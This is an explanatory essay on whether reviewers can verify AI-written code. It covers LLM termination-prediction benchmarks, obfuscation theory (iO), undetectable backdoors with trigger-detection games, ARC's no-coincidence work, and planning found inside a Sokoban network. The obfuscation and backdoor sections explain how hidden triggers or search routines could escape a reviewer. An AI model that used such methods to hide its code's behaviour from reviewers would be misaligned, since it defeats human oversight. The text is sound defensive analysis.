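The largest contest, the International Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP), compared 62 tools in 2025 (Beyer and Strejček, *Improvements in Software Verification and Witness Validation*, 2025). Its termination category had 2,328 C programs. PROTON came first, followed by UAutomizer and AProVE, and SV-COMP (2026) lists the same top three in the same order this year. A tool earns two points for correctly finding that a program always halts and one point for a confirmed finding that it can run forever. PROTON scored more than 3,520 in 2025,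 so it must have solved at least three-quarters of the programs, averaged over the four subcategories. The figure is probably higher, because about a third of the programs can earn only one point. Not all of these answers are proofs, because when PROTON finds no endless loop, it falls back on checks that its developers consider high-confidence.

Provers do much worse on problems designed to be difficult. *termCOMP ’26* (Frohn, 2026) reports the results of a separate competition in July, which mostly uses small rewriting systems, lists of rules for replacing one expression with another. One prover found 131 proofs that no tool had found before, all for problems from a single contributor. Another contributor, Jörg Endrullis, submitted 30 new examples that were supposed to run forever without looping. The tools left 22 of them unsolved. They also proved that four of the examples do loop and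 that one halts, and a separate program checked these proofs, so even the designer had misjudged five of his examples. One tool gave a faulty proof for another example. Elsewhere in the competition, two tools gave contradictory answers, and the organizers could not resolve the conflict.

### Language models as reviewers

AI systems now review much of the code that other AI systems write, so it matters whether a language model can predict what a program will do from its text. In *CWM*, Copet, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could predict if a Python program would halt. Another model had translated the programs from C, and the researchers checked by hand that each translation still halted or ran forever as the original did. They expected the task to be difficult because termination is undecidable. The models CWM and Qwen3 were each right about 94% of the time on the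 first attempt when they could reason before answering.

*LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test on all 2,328 of SV-COMP's C programs. Each model had to decide whether a program halts on every input. If it answered no, it also had to describe an endless run as a graph of program states, and UAutomizer checked whether the description was valid. The F1 scores below, where 1 is perfect, combine how often a model's answers of a given kind were right with what share of the programs of that kind it identified.

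| Model | F1, always halts | F1, can run forever | Valid proofs among correct "can run forever" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 40.7% |
| CWM | 0.91 | 0.80 | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.49 | 27.3% |

The competition deducts 16 points for wrongly claiming that a program can run forever and 32 for wrongly claiming that it always halts. With one attempt at each program, GPT-4o scored −5,145. Sultan and colleagues therefore also asked each model ten times and recorded "don't know" unless all ten answers agreed. This raised Qwen3-32B's score from 225 to 2,895. GPT-5 scored 3,520 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, which would have put them second and third, behind PROTON, but they weren't official entries and ran under different conditions from the provers. Both models date from 2025, and newer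 ones may well do better.

These results are impressive and count against any argument that undecidability makes AI review of ordinary code hopeless. They are less reassuring about a reviewer that has to be sound, because even the best models gave a valid proof for only about two in five of the endless runs they correctly identified. Most of the rejected proofs had the right format but described a run that the checker couldn't confirm. Part of the difficulty was having to give the proof as a graph. On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 87% of its first attempts right when it only had to state which inputs make the program run forever, compared with 80% for the graphs. On 40 further programs that involved products and squares, it was right 77% of the time, and its mistakes included conditions that covered only some of the inputs that cause an endless run.

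The models didn't have to give a proof when they answered that a program always halts. Yet that answer is closer to what a reviewer of the delayed router needs, because "always halts" and "never starts a search" are both claims about every possible run. If a model is usually right about such claims, its answer is good evidence, but it comes without a proof that a separate program could check.

Performance also fell as programs got longer, and Sultan and colleagues found that GPT-5's errors were concentrated in programs that run several threads at once. Nine out of ten test programs had at most 20,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read, whereas the Bun rewrite added more than a million lines. Models may also have seen some of the test programs during training, but renaming functions and variables didn't change the scores, which suggests that the models weren't just remembering answers.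 Sultan and colleagues left more thorough tests for later work, including tests on programs rewritten to mislead the model without changing what the programs do.

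## Obfuscated programs

Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it computes the same function but its workings are hard to extract. Companies do it to protect trade secrets, and some programmers do it for fun. The winning entry of the 1998 International Obfuscated C Code Contest converts between text and Morse code, but few people would guess this from reading its dozen or so lines, which are mostly punctuation.

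The undecidability theorems apply only to programs that might run forever or that accept infinitely many inputs. The warehouse table and the warehouse search do neither, so a tester can run all 256 requests and log every step. But if someone has obfuscated the program, the log may be a long list of seemingly meaningless operations, and the tester still has to work out whether they amount to a search. Obfuscation could also affect far more programs than undecidability, which guarantees only that each checker fails on some programs, possibly very odd ones. A perfect obfuscator could turn any program, including an ordinary router, into one that no checker could decipher in a reasonable time.

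An analysis, whether by a person or an automatic tool, is "reasonable", or efficient, in the standard sense if the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the program's size.

### The virtual black box

Ideally, the text of an obfuscated program would be no more useful to an analyst than a sealed box that runs the program. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2012), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the full version of a paper from 2001, call this a virtual black box. Let O(P) be the obfuscated version of a program P. For every efficient analyst A that reads O(P) and answers 0 or 1, there must be an efficient simulator S that can only run P on inputs of its choice and yet answers almost the same way:

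| Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S, running P, answers 1] | ≤ α(size of P).

Here α is negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of the size. The obfuscated program must also compute the same function as P and be at most moderately larger and slower.

Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program. The idea is easiest to see with two programs.

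1. Choose a random password and a random reply, each 128 bits long. Program C returns the reply when its input is the password, and zeros for any other input.
2. Program D takes the text of another program as its input. It runs that program on the password for a limited number of steps and returns 1 if the result is the reply, and 0 otherwise.
3. Obfuscate both. An analyst who has the two texts can give the text of C to D, and D returns 1. If somebody has replaced C with a program that always returns zeros, D returns 0.
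4. A tester who can only run C and D has practically no chance of noticing the replacement, because that would require guessing the password.

However badly the obfuscator scrambles C, the scrambled program must still return the reply when it receives the password, so step 3 always works. An analyst can therefore learn something from the programs' texts that running the programs doesn't reveal. To get the same result for a single program, Barak and colleagues combine C and D into one program and run it on its own text. A program with a fixed input size can't do this because its text is too long to fit. For that case, they use encryption that lets the analyst work through the program one operation at a time on an encrypted password.

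Researchers have also constructed programs that are even harder to hide. An analyst who has the code of any program that computes the same function as one of these can reconstruct all of the original source code, in time roughly proportional to the square of the running time. But a tester who can only run the program can't learn even one particular bit of that source code.

The theorem by Barak and colleagues rules out a universal obfuscator of the strongest kind, but it gives a reviewer limited help because it leaves open whether someone could hide the workings of a warehouse router. Their counterexample, which they admit is somewhat contrived, relies on a component that tests other programs for a password, and a router contains no such component.

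### Indistinguishability obfuscation

The same paper proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). It applies to circuits, which are fixed networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. A circuit has no loops and always finishes, but it can carry out any program with limited input length and running time once every step is written out. An obfuscator achieves iO if, for any two circuits of the same size that compute the same function, no efficient analyst can tell their obfuscated versions apart with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

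*Indistinguishability obfuscation* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2022) explains iO with an example about polynomials. One person might write (x + y)^16 − (x − y)^16, and another might write the same polynomial as a sum of eight terms. If both expand their formulas and sort the terms, they get identical text, so nobody can tell who started with which formula. This canonical form hides every choice made in writing the original. Computing a canonical form is usually infeasible for large circuits, so iO uses a randomized substitute that only has to look the same to efficient analysts, whichever version of the circuit it came from.

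If speed doesn't matter, iO is easy. Barak and colleagues point out that an obfuscator could go through all circuits of the given size in alphabetical order and return the first that computes the right function. They also proved that an efficient iO obfuscator would hide the difference between two programs about as well as any other obfuscator, provided that it first pads them to a suitable size. If one runs another obfuscator on a program and then applies iO to the output, the result looks like iO applied to the padded original, because the output and the padded original compute the same function. Applying iO to the padded original therefore hides whatever the other obfuscator would have hidden.

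It took a long time to find an efficient method. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman suggested a "one-way compiler" in their 1976 paper on public-key cryptography, but Garg and colleagues proposed the first mathematical candidate for indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) in 2013, using a new tool called multilinear maps. Many variants followed, and Jain and colleagues describe repeated cycles in which someone broke a construction or its underlying assumption and someone else repaired it.

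*Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2021) gave a construction of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) and proved it secure if four problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Each problem had been studied and used for other purposes before anyone applied it to iO.

| Assumption | What efficient algorithms supposedly can't do |
|---|---|
| Learning With Errors | Tell random numbers from the results of linear equations when every result has a small random error |
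| Learning Parity with Noise | Do the same when most results are exact and a few have large errors |
| Very simple pseudorandom generators | Tell random bits from the output of a formula that stretches a short random string and uses only a few of its bits for each output bit |
| Decision Linear | Recognize, in certain mathematical groups, whether one hidden number is the sum of two others |

The proof assumes that these problems are subexponentially hard, which is a stronger assumption than usual. A later version by the same researchers no longer needs Learning With Errors. Both versions rest on unproven assumptions, and a large quantum computer would break the construction because it could solve the Decision Linear problem.

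The construction first builds another cryptographic tool, functional encryption, and then converts it to iO by a complex transformation. In their 2022 survey, Jain and colleagues still listed as an open question whether any version could be efficient enough to implement. Programmers who want to hide code therefore use informal tricks, which have a poor record. A 2021 contest received 97 programs obfuscated this way, and people broke all 97 before it ended. A determined expert could probably have undone the obfuscation in any code a reviewer came across at that time, but few reviewers can call on as many experts as a contest attracts.

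### The two routers after obfuscation

Assume that an efficient iO obfuscator exists, and apply it to the table and the search.

First we write both routers as circuits. The search becomes longer because its loop must be written out for the most repeats it could need on 16 squares. Then we pad the smaller circuit with gates that don't affect its output, until the two are the same size, so that an analyst can't identify them by counting gates. Both circuits return the same route for each of the 256 requests, so they meet the conditions of the definition. We obfuscate both and toss a coin to choose which one to give the analyst.

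No efficient analyst can tell which of the two routers the obfuscated circuit came from with a chance of success noticeably better than 50%. This holds even if the analyst has both original circuits and knows exactly how the obfuscator works, except for its random choices. Timing the runs doesn't help either, because a circuit uses the same gates for every request.

It is hard to say whether the obfuscated search contains an optimizer. With only 256 possible requests, a very simple obfuscator can run the program on each one and write the answers in a table in a standard order. It turns both routers into identical text, a lookup table that contains no search even when the source did. Knowing which router the text came from therefore doesn't help determine whether the text contains a search here.

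This simple obfuscator is useless for long inputs, since the table doubles in size with each extra bit. A cryptographically obfuscated program might instead carry out the original steps in encrypted form, and then one could argue that it still contains the search. Hubinger and colleagues' definition also requires an explicitly represented objective. It's unclear whether a destination counts as explicitly represented if finding it in the program would take centuries of computing.

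A sharper definition of "contains an optimizer" would not help a reviewer tell the two obfuscated routers apart. If the definition is efficient to check, the check must give the same verdict on both routers almost every time, because no efficient analyst can reliably distinguish them. Such a definition can't count the obfuscated search as an optimizer without also counting the obfuscated table. A definition that takes too long to check might separate them, but no reviewer could find out the answer.

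A company might want its AI system to mark every search routine in a way that survives later rewriting. Barak and colleagues proved that if efficient indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exists, no mark that leaves a program's function unchanged can resist removal, even occasionally. Obfuscating the program would remove the mark, since otherwise an analyst could use it to tell a marked program from an unmarked one after obfuscation, which iO rules out.

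Losing the structural information does little harm in the 256-request warehouse, because the owner can still run the program on every request. The loss matters when the owner had no other way to predict what the program would do on untried requests.

### Rare inputs

An obfuscated program must still give the right outputs, so anyone who has it can run it. But if it accepts too many inputs to try them all, a tester can try only a sample.

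Suppose the router also receives a 64-bit order number, and that for exactly one order number it sends the robot to a different destination. A tester who tried a million random order numbers every second for a year would have about a 1 in 600,000 chance of finding it. After N random tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/N. That bound covers future requests only if they come from the same mix as the tests, so it doesn't cover requests from somebody who knows the special order number and sends it deliberately.

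In readable code, the router's special order number would probably appear in an if-statement, and a reviewer would ask what it was for. The definition of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) doesn't by itself guarantee that an obfuscator would hide the number, because routers with and without it compute different functions. Whether anyone could hide it depends on how much an analyst can learn about a circuit's behavior from reading it, beyond what running it would show.

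### Rice's theorem for circuits

Rice's theorem does not apply directly to circuits, because any question about a circuit's behavior can be answered by trying all its inputs. Researchers have instead looked for a version of the theorem about whether such questions can be answered efficiently. Bernd Borchert and Frank Stephan began with properties that depend only on how many inputs make a circuit output 1.

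A reviewer would care about some of these counting properties, such as whether the router never sends the robot through square 7. If a circuit runs the router and outputs 1 when the route passes through square 7, the property holds exactly when no input makes the circuit output 1. Borchert and Stephan proved that every counting property that some counts have and others lack is UP-hard. UP is the class of problems where a yes answer has exactly one short certificate that is quick to check, so an efficient checker for any such property would efficiently solve every problem in UP. Nobody knows how to do that, and UP is closely connected to the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

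*A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem*, by Hemaspaandra and Rothe, strengthened the result to problems where a yes answer can have any fixed number of certificates. The situation is worse for square 7, because when only finitely many counts qualify, such as only zero, an efficient checker would show that P = NP. That would mean every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, which most computer scientists think is false.

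Barak and colleagues conjectured more broadly that if an efficient analyst can decide a behavioral property by reading a circuit, then an efficient tester can also decide it knowing only the circuit's size and running it on chosen inputs. For example, an analyst can easily tell whether a circuit returns 0 when its input is all zeros, but reading the circuit adds nothing because a tester can find out with a single run.

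Barak and colleagues couldn't settle this conjecture, which they called the scaled-down Rice's theorem. Assuming one-way functions exist, they disproved a more general form, in which the analyst has to be right only about certain kinds of circuits. Their unhideable programs are the counterexample. Someone who can read such a program's code can reconstruct the original source and look up a bit of it, while someone who can only run the program can't do better than guess that bit.

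Later work calls the conjecture the Black-Box Hypothesis. In *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?*, Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues (2017) noted that it implies P ≠ NP, so it is unlikely to be proved soon. If P = NP, someone reading a circuit could quickly tell whether it always outputs 0 or outputs 1 for a single random input, while someone who could only test it would have to find that input by luck. Impagliazzo and colleagues also showed that some kinds of counterexample to the hypothesis would give an unexpectedly fast way to tell whether a circuit ever outputs 1, and conjectured that the hypothesis fails only if that problem is easy.

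Like Rice's theorem, the results about counting properties do not rule out answering the question for a particular program. For example, a person who reads "if order number = 7731" in the code learns of a special case that a year of testing would probably miss. These results also apply only to a program's behavior. The result about the two obfuscated routers covers questions about structure, such as whether a program searches.

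### Does an AI without goals obfuscate?

The main objection is that an AI system without goals of its own has no reason to hide anything, and nobody produces cryptographic obfuscation by accident. A reviewer could also reject an obfuscated router because it would be enormous and strange. These points hold for indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), but they are much weaker for code that is merely hard to read.

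An AI system may obfuscate a program because its customer wants to hide something. Barak and colleagues describe a seller who has found a fast way to factor numbers and wants to sell programs that use the method without revealing it. An AI system that follows instructions would obfuscate such a program if the seller asked.

Programs also become unreadable when nobody wants them to. Barak and colleagues remark that "total unintelligibility is the natural state of computer programs", and that programmers have to work hard to keep a program out of that state. A request for speed can be enough. Number the squares of an empty four-by-four floor from 0 to 15, and let f be a 16-bit number with one bit for each square. Now consider this line:

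```
f = (f | (f<<1 & 0xEEEE) | (f>>1 & 0x7777) | f<<4 | f>>4) & 0xFFFF
```

If the bits of f mark the squares that the robot can reach so far, the line adds every neighboring square. This is one round of breadth-first search on the whole floor at once. The two constants stop the search from wrapping around the left and right edges, and racks would require other constants. The line contains no list of squares and doesn't mention a route, so a checker with a library of ordinary search routines would probably miss it. A programmer or an AI system might write it this way simply because it is fast.

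An experienced programmer could decode that line in a few minutes, and no theorem guarantees that fast code is hard to analyze. Neural networks are a more serious example. Training adjusts a very large number of weights to improve a score, and the result is unreadable at first sight, although nobody tried to obfuscate it. Patient analysis can still sometimes reveal how a network works, and researchers have found planning inside one.

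Repeated revision can also favor unreadable code. If the reviewer rejects every optimizer that is easy to see, any optimizer in the version that passes will be hard to see. A reviewer who also rejects unclear code would remove most of this effect.

### Backdoors that appear only when triggered

The router with one special order number has a backdoor, a change that makes a program behave differently on a secret input called the trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can put a backdoor in a trained model that no efficient inspection will detect.

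A reviewer might instead try only to recognize the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) studied this problem in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) as a game between an attacker and a defender, played with functions that return 0 or 1.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an original function f from some class, and a probability distribution over inputs.
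2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a small fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which. The defender can read the function's full description.

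The trigger must be random. If the attacker could choose both functions after seeing the trigger, they could swap the roles of the original and backdoored functions, and the defender could do no better than guess.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win by learning. The defender collects random examples of the function's answers, predicts from them what the answer on the given input should be, and compares the prediction with the real answer. Since f* agrees with f almost everywhere, the examples will probably contain no altered answers, and the prediction will be about f. The defender repeats this with fresh examples and takes a majority vote. Christiano and colleagues proved that the best possible chance of winning is

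max(1/2, 1 − Θ(d·ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor and d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a billion, the defender fails about once in a million games, give or take that constant.

This covers circuits too, because the VC dimension of a class can't exceed the number of bits needed to describe one of its functions. A rare enough backdoor in a circuit of limited size is therefore always detectable in principle, but the defender may need an impossible amount of computing. Christiano and colleagues proved that if efficient iO exists, along with a standard kind of pseudorandom function, no efficient defender can win the game reliably for circuits of polynomial size, even when given the complete circuit and the trigger.

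The defender does better with simpler classes. Any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples is also efficiently defendable, though some efficiently defendable classes cannot be learned efficiently. For decision trees of polynomial size, with all inputs equally likely, Christiano and colleagues found a defense that takes no longer than running the tree once.

A decision tree reads one bit of the input at a time until it reaches an answer, and this structure helps a defender block a backdoor. Suppose the original tree and the backdoored tree each have at most 1,000 endpoints. The probability that a tree reads 20 or more bits of a random input is at most 1,000/2^20, or about 0.1%, so the original tree almost certainly reads fewer than 20 bits of a randomly chosen trigger. Now consider all inputs that match the trigger on every bit that either tree reads from it. The two trees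 disagree on all of these inputs, just as they do on the trigger. If the trees read k bits of the trigger in total, these inputs make up at least 1/2^k of all inputs. A backdoor that affects at most one input in a trillion therefore requires k to be at least 40, so the backdoored tree must read more than 20 bits of the trigger. The defender can reject any input on which the tree reads 20 or more bits.

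The game assumes an attacker who knows the defense and does everything possible to beat it. An AI system without goals would not do this, so the negative result for circuits is a worst case for AI-written code. The result still shows that access to the full program and the suspicious input is not always enough for the defense to succeed.

### Explanations for unlikely behavior

ARC's more recent work starts from the idea that if a circuit does something a randomly wired circuit would almost never do, something in its structure should explain it. ARC calls this the no-coincidence principle, and in 2025 it published a precise version, the computational no-coincidence conjecture.

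The conjecture is about reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs. Suppose such a circuit has 3n input bits and 3n output bits, and no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. A random circuit is very unlikely to have this property. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing an output that does too. We would expect about 1,000 such outputs, and the chance of getting none is around 10^−445. The conjecture is that there is an efficient way to check a proposed explanation against a circuit. The checker must accept some reasonably short explanation for every circuit with the property, and must reject every explanation for 99% of random circuits.

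An explanation in this sense can be weaker than a proof, because the checker may sometimes accept a circuit that lacks the property. If every fact of this kind had a short proof, the conjecture would be true. Refuting the conjecture would therefore show that some of these facts have no short proofs, which would settle whether NP equals coNP, a famous open problem in complexity theory.

Even if the conjecture is true, a reviewer might be unable to find the explanation. The explanation for an obfuscated circuit could consist of the original source, the random choices the obfuscator made, and an explanation for the source. Anyone who had these could run the obfuscator again and compare the results, but extracting them from the finished circuit may be infeasible. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher, speaking only for himself, says this is why ARC plans to watch neural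 networks during training and record structure as it forms. He writes that if someone could obfuscate a network's weights, analyzing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case.

The same approach is easier for AI-written code. People rarely read the machine code that a compiler produces, because they can read the source and run the compiler themselves. A reviewer could likewise ask an AI system for a readable version of the router and the tool that turned it into the fast one. If the tool reliably preserves what a program does, the reviewer can judge the fast router's behavior from the readable version. This doesn't work if the system wrote the unreadable version directly.

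The theory behind ARC's plan is at an early stage. The researcher describes many of the ideas about identifying structure as half-baked, and says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. He adds that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". ARC has made more progress on networks with random weights. For one common type, it has an algorithm that estimates a network's average output directly from the weights, and does this more efficiently than sampling for typical weights. The weights of a trained network are far from random, so the algorithm would also need a description of the structure that training added.

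## A Sokoban-playing network in which planning was found

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push, such as into a corner, can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 researchers trained a neural network to play the game and suspected from its play that it planned ahead. By 2025 researchers had found the plans inside networks of the same design. Training produced the planning method by adjusting about 1.3 million weights, and researchers worked out much of how it operates even though no programmer wrote it.

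### Behavior that suggested planning

Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained the original network in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). They used reinforcement learning, in which a system plays many games and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. The network gained 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing a level, and it lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for each step. The training was model-free, meaning the network had no built-in search procedure or simulator for trying out future moves.

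The network has three layers, and each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. A layer updates a square's numbers mainly from the numbers for that square and its immediate neighbors, using the same weights everywhere on the board. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move, and the stored numbers carry over to the next move.

After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of levels it had never seen. Guez and colleagues proposed that a planner should cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data, and do better with more time to compute. They chose these criteria to avoid defining planning by a system's inner workings. The network met all three. It had trained on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by only 3.5% with seven. On harder levels, making it stand still for up to ten steps at the start improved its results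 by about 5%. Nothing on the board changes while the player stands still, so the wait can only help if the network is still computing something useful.

That result is evidence against the network being a simple lookup table, which would return the same move however long it waited. But it doesn't show what the network computes. Guez and colleagues asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly, and they preferred a definition that includes it. A reviewer looking for an optimizer needs to tell a planner from an imitation of one, because the warehouse table also imitates a planner perfectly.

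### Reading and changing the plans

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examined the inside of a network with the same design. To count as planning, the network had to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. Bush and colleagues guessed in advance that a planner would store two facts about each square: the direction in which a box will next leave it, and the direction from which the player will next step onto it. Either can also be "never".

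They looked for these facts with linear probes, which are simple formulas that predict something from weighted sums of a network's internal numbers. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for one square, and had 160 weights, too few to do much planning of its own. The probes predicted the network's later moves far better than similar probes given only the picture of the board.

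The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some parts of the routes grew forward from the boxes, while others grew backward from the targets. In some levels, a direct route appeared first, and a longer one that avoided an obstacle then replaced it. When Bush and colleagues made the network wait for five steps, the predictions became more accurate during the wait.

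A probe can detect information that a network stores but never uses, so Bush and colleagues also tried to change the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally takes the short one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the numbers for squares on the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction to the numbers at the start of the long route. An attempt succeeded if the network then solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels for the player's route and 200 for a box's route.

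| Route changed | Patterns used | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's | From the probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | From the probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random patterns worked surprisingly often, though results varied widely between patterns. The probes' patterns did much better in every layer. Bush and colleagues also tested copies of the network saved during training, and found that it reliably benefited from waiting only after the probes could read its plans well.

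These levels were small and specially made. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the network and used a standard set of difficult levels. Their probe for box directions predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Changing what this probe read sent a box in the intended direction 49% of the time. The rate rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted success in any one. Changes that would have left a box stuck tended to fail, and if the researchers stopped interfering, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

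Taufeeque and colleagues also explained why the player sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step lowers its score. They recorded 13,702 such cycles, most starting within the first five steps of a level. The probe's accuracy rose about 60% faster during cycles than at comparable moments in other games. Making the network wait six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early cycles. When they trained new networks with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, those networks replaced many of the cycles with standing still. So most of the cycles give the network time to plan, although they would look like wasted steps to someone watching.

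### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plan without probes. The network has 96 channels, 32 in each layer, and each channel holds one number per square. Some channels correspond directly to moves. A "box right" channel, for example, is high on every square from which a box will later move right. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and identified 59 that hold the planned paths of the boxes and the player. Of the other 37, some record where things are or what the next move is, and 21 have no clear meaning.

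Because the plan is visible in single channels, they could read from the weights how the network builds it.

1. **Starting a path.** Some weights respond to the colors of the boxes, the player and the targets, and raise the path channels on squares next to them.
2. **Extending it.** Other weights copy a high value to the next square in the same direction, working forward from boxes and backward from targets. Weaker weights copy it to a channel for a different direction, so paths turn mainly when they can't continue straight ahead.
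3. **Pruning it.** At a wall, the channel's value becomes negative. The extension weights carry the negative value back along the path and erase its last few squares, which lets a different path grow.
4. **Choosing.** If two directions compete on one square, each reduces the other's value until only the stronger remains.

When two boxes have to pass through the same square in different directions, the network keeps the second box's move in a separate long-term channel until the first box has gone.

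The researchers tested this account by interfering with the network. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. (Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%.) In one level, they forced the values at a wall to be positive, and the network planned a route through the wall. In another, with two equally good routes, they removed the weights that make "down" and "right" compete, and both routes stayed active. After they multiplied the extension weights by 1.4, a version of the network adapted to larger boards solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

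These results are much stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because the account correctly predicted how the network would fail and how to improve it. The researchers also found the same kinds of extending and competing weights in four networks trained from other random starting points.

### Is the network an optimizer?

Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer requires a search through options and an explicitly represented objective. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. They had failed to find a stored value for each plan, and the waiting time a level required was unrelated to how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

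In the 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They write that their work settles "in the affirmative" whether mesa-optimizers that act as agents exist. A mesa-optimizer is Hubinger and colleagues' term for an optimizer that arises inside a system through training.

The change is justified for search, because the later work found both competing paths in the same channels and the weights that select between them. The network compares parts of paths rather than whole plans, but the 2024 definition of search already allowed that.

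It is less clear whether the network represents its objective explicitly. The path channels work somewhat like a score, since targets raise their values, walls lower them, and the network selects the higher value. But these values don't reflect the length of a route, even though the network lost points for every step during training. The network usually takes the shorter of two routes because it extends paths from both ends, and the two ends of a shorter path meet sooner. The researchers used this knowledge to make it take the longer route.

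The warehouse search, which also prefers short routes only implicitly, counts as an optimizer because it holds its destination in memory. The Sokoban network likewise stores the positions of the targets and grows paths from them, so it is reasonable to count it too. Anyone who requires a separate formula that scores each finished plan would have to exclude both. (The network does output an estimate of its future reward, but that estimate is for use in training, and its moves come from a different output.)

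### What the discovery depended on

The network was small enough for people to inspect every channel. It also stores separate numbers for each square, which made inspection easier because a plan appears as a picture on the board. Language models have thousands of times as many weights, and their internal numbers have no similar spatial layout.

The researchers also knew the task, so they could recognize a Sokoban plan and build levels with exactly two routes to test it. Bush and colleagues had reason to look for planning because the network's behavior had already suggested it, and they started with a specific guess about what the network would store. Even with these advantages, six years passed between the first paper and the analysis of the weights, although nobody worked on the problem continuously. A reviewer with a program of unknown purpose would have to guess both the task and the form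 of the plan.

Failing to find a search in a program is weak evidence that there isn't one, at least while the methods are this new. In 2024 the researchers found no mechanism in the network for choosing between plans, and in 2025 they found one that the earlier methods had missed. Similarly, editing the player's planned direction with a probe worked at best 20.7% of the time, but editing the path channels for the player's movement worked 53.2% of the time.

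The account is also incomplete, because 21 channels have no label and additional computation in the network can't be ruled out. There is no evidence of a second search with a different target, but a sound checker would have to exclude one. Nothing in training favored hiding the plan, so finding it doesn't conflict with the worst-case results about obfuscated programs.

Work on larger models has produced more limited explanations. Taufeeque and colleagues compare their results with a 2025 study of the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The explanations in that study hold only for the prompts studied, whereas an explanation based on weights applies to every input. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal.

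A structural test that didn't depend on the task would avoid some of these difficulties. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) propose three classes of system, which they illustrate with thermostats and simple electronic components. Class I systems react to input without memory. Class II systems have memory but process information by fixed rules. Class III systems change their own rules as a result of earlier activity, and only these can be agents, though not all of them are.

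It is unclear which class the Sokoban network belongs in. Its weights don't change after training, which suggests Class II. In that case, a system that plans 50 steps ahead couldn't be an agent. But its layers contain gates, which adjust the effect of new input according to what the network has stored. These might count as changing rules, which would put the network in Class III. Either way, the test doesn't identify optimizers, because a filter that adjusts itself to background noise could be in Class III without searching for anything.

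### Which goal does it have?

A reviewer who accepts that the Sokoban network is an optimizer may want to know its goal. MacDermott and colleagues' measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, can score any candidate goal by how well it predicts the network's moves. The method requires running other policies in the same environment, and they warn that it may be infeasible in complicated environments. A single Sokoban level would be manageable, since there are at most about 38 million ways to place the player and four boxes on an 8-by-8 floor. With four possible moves at each step, the maximum score for a 30-move solution is 30 × log 4, or about 41.6. The mouse's maximum was only 0.69 because it made a single choice, which provides much less evidence.

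The score would still not reflect the planning that the researchers found inside the network. The network paces to give itself time to plan, but those steps would count against the goal of finishing quickly.

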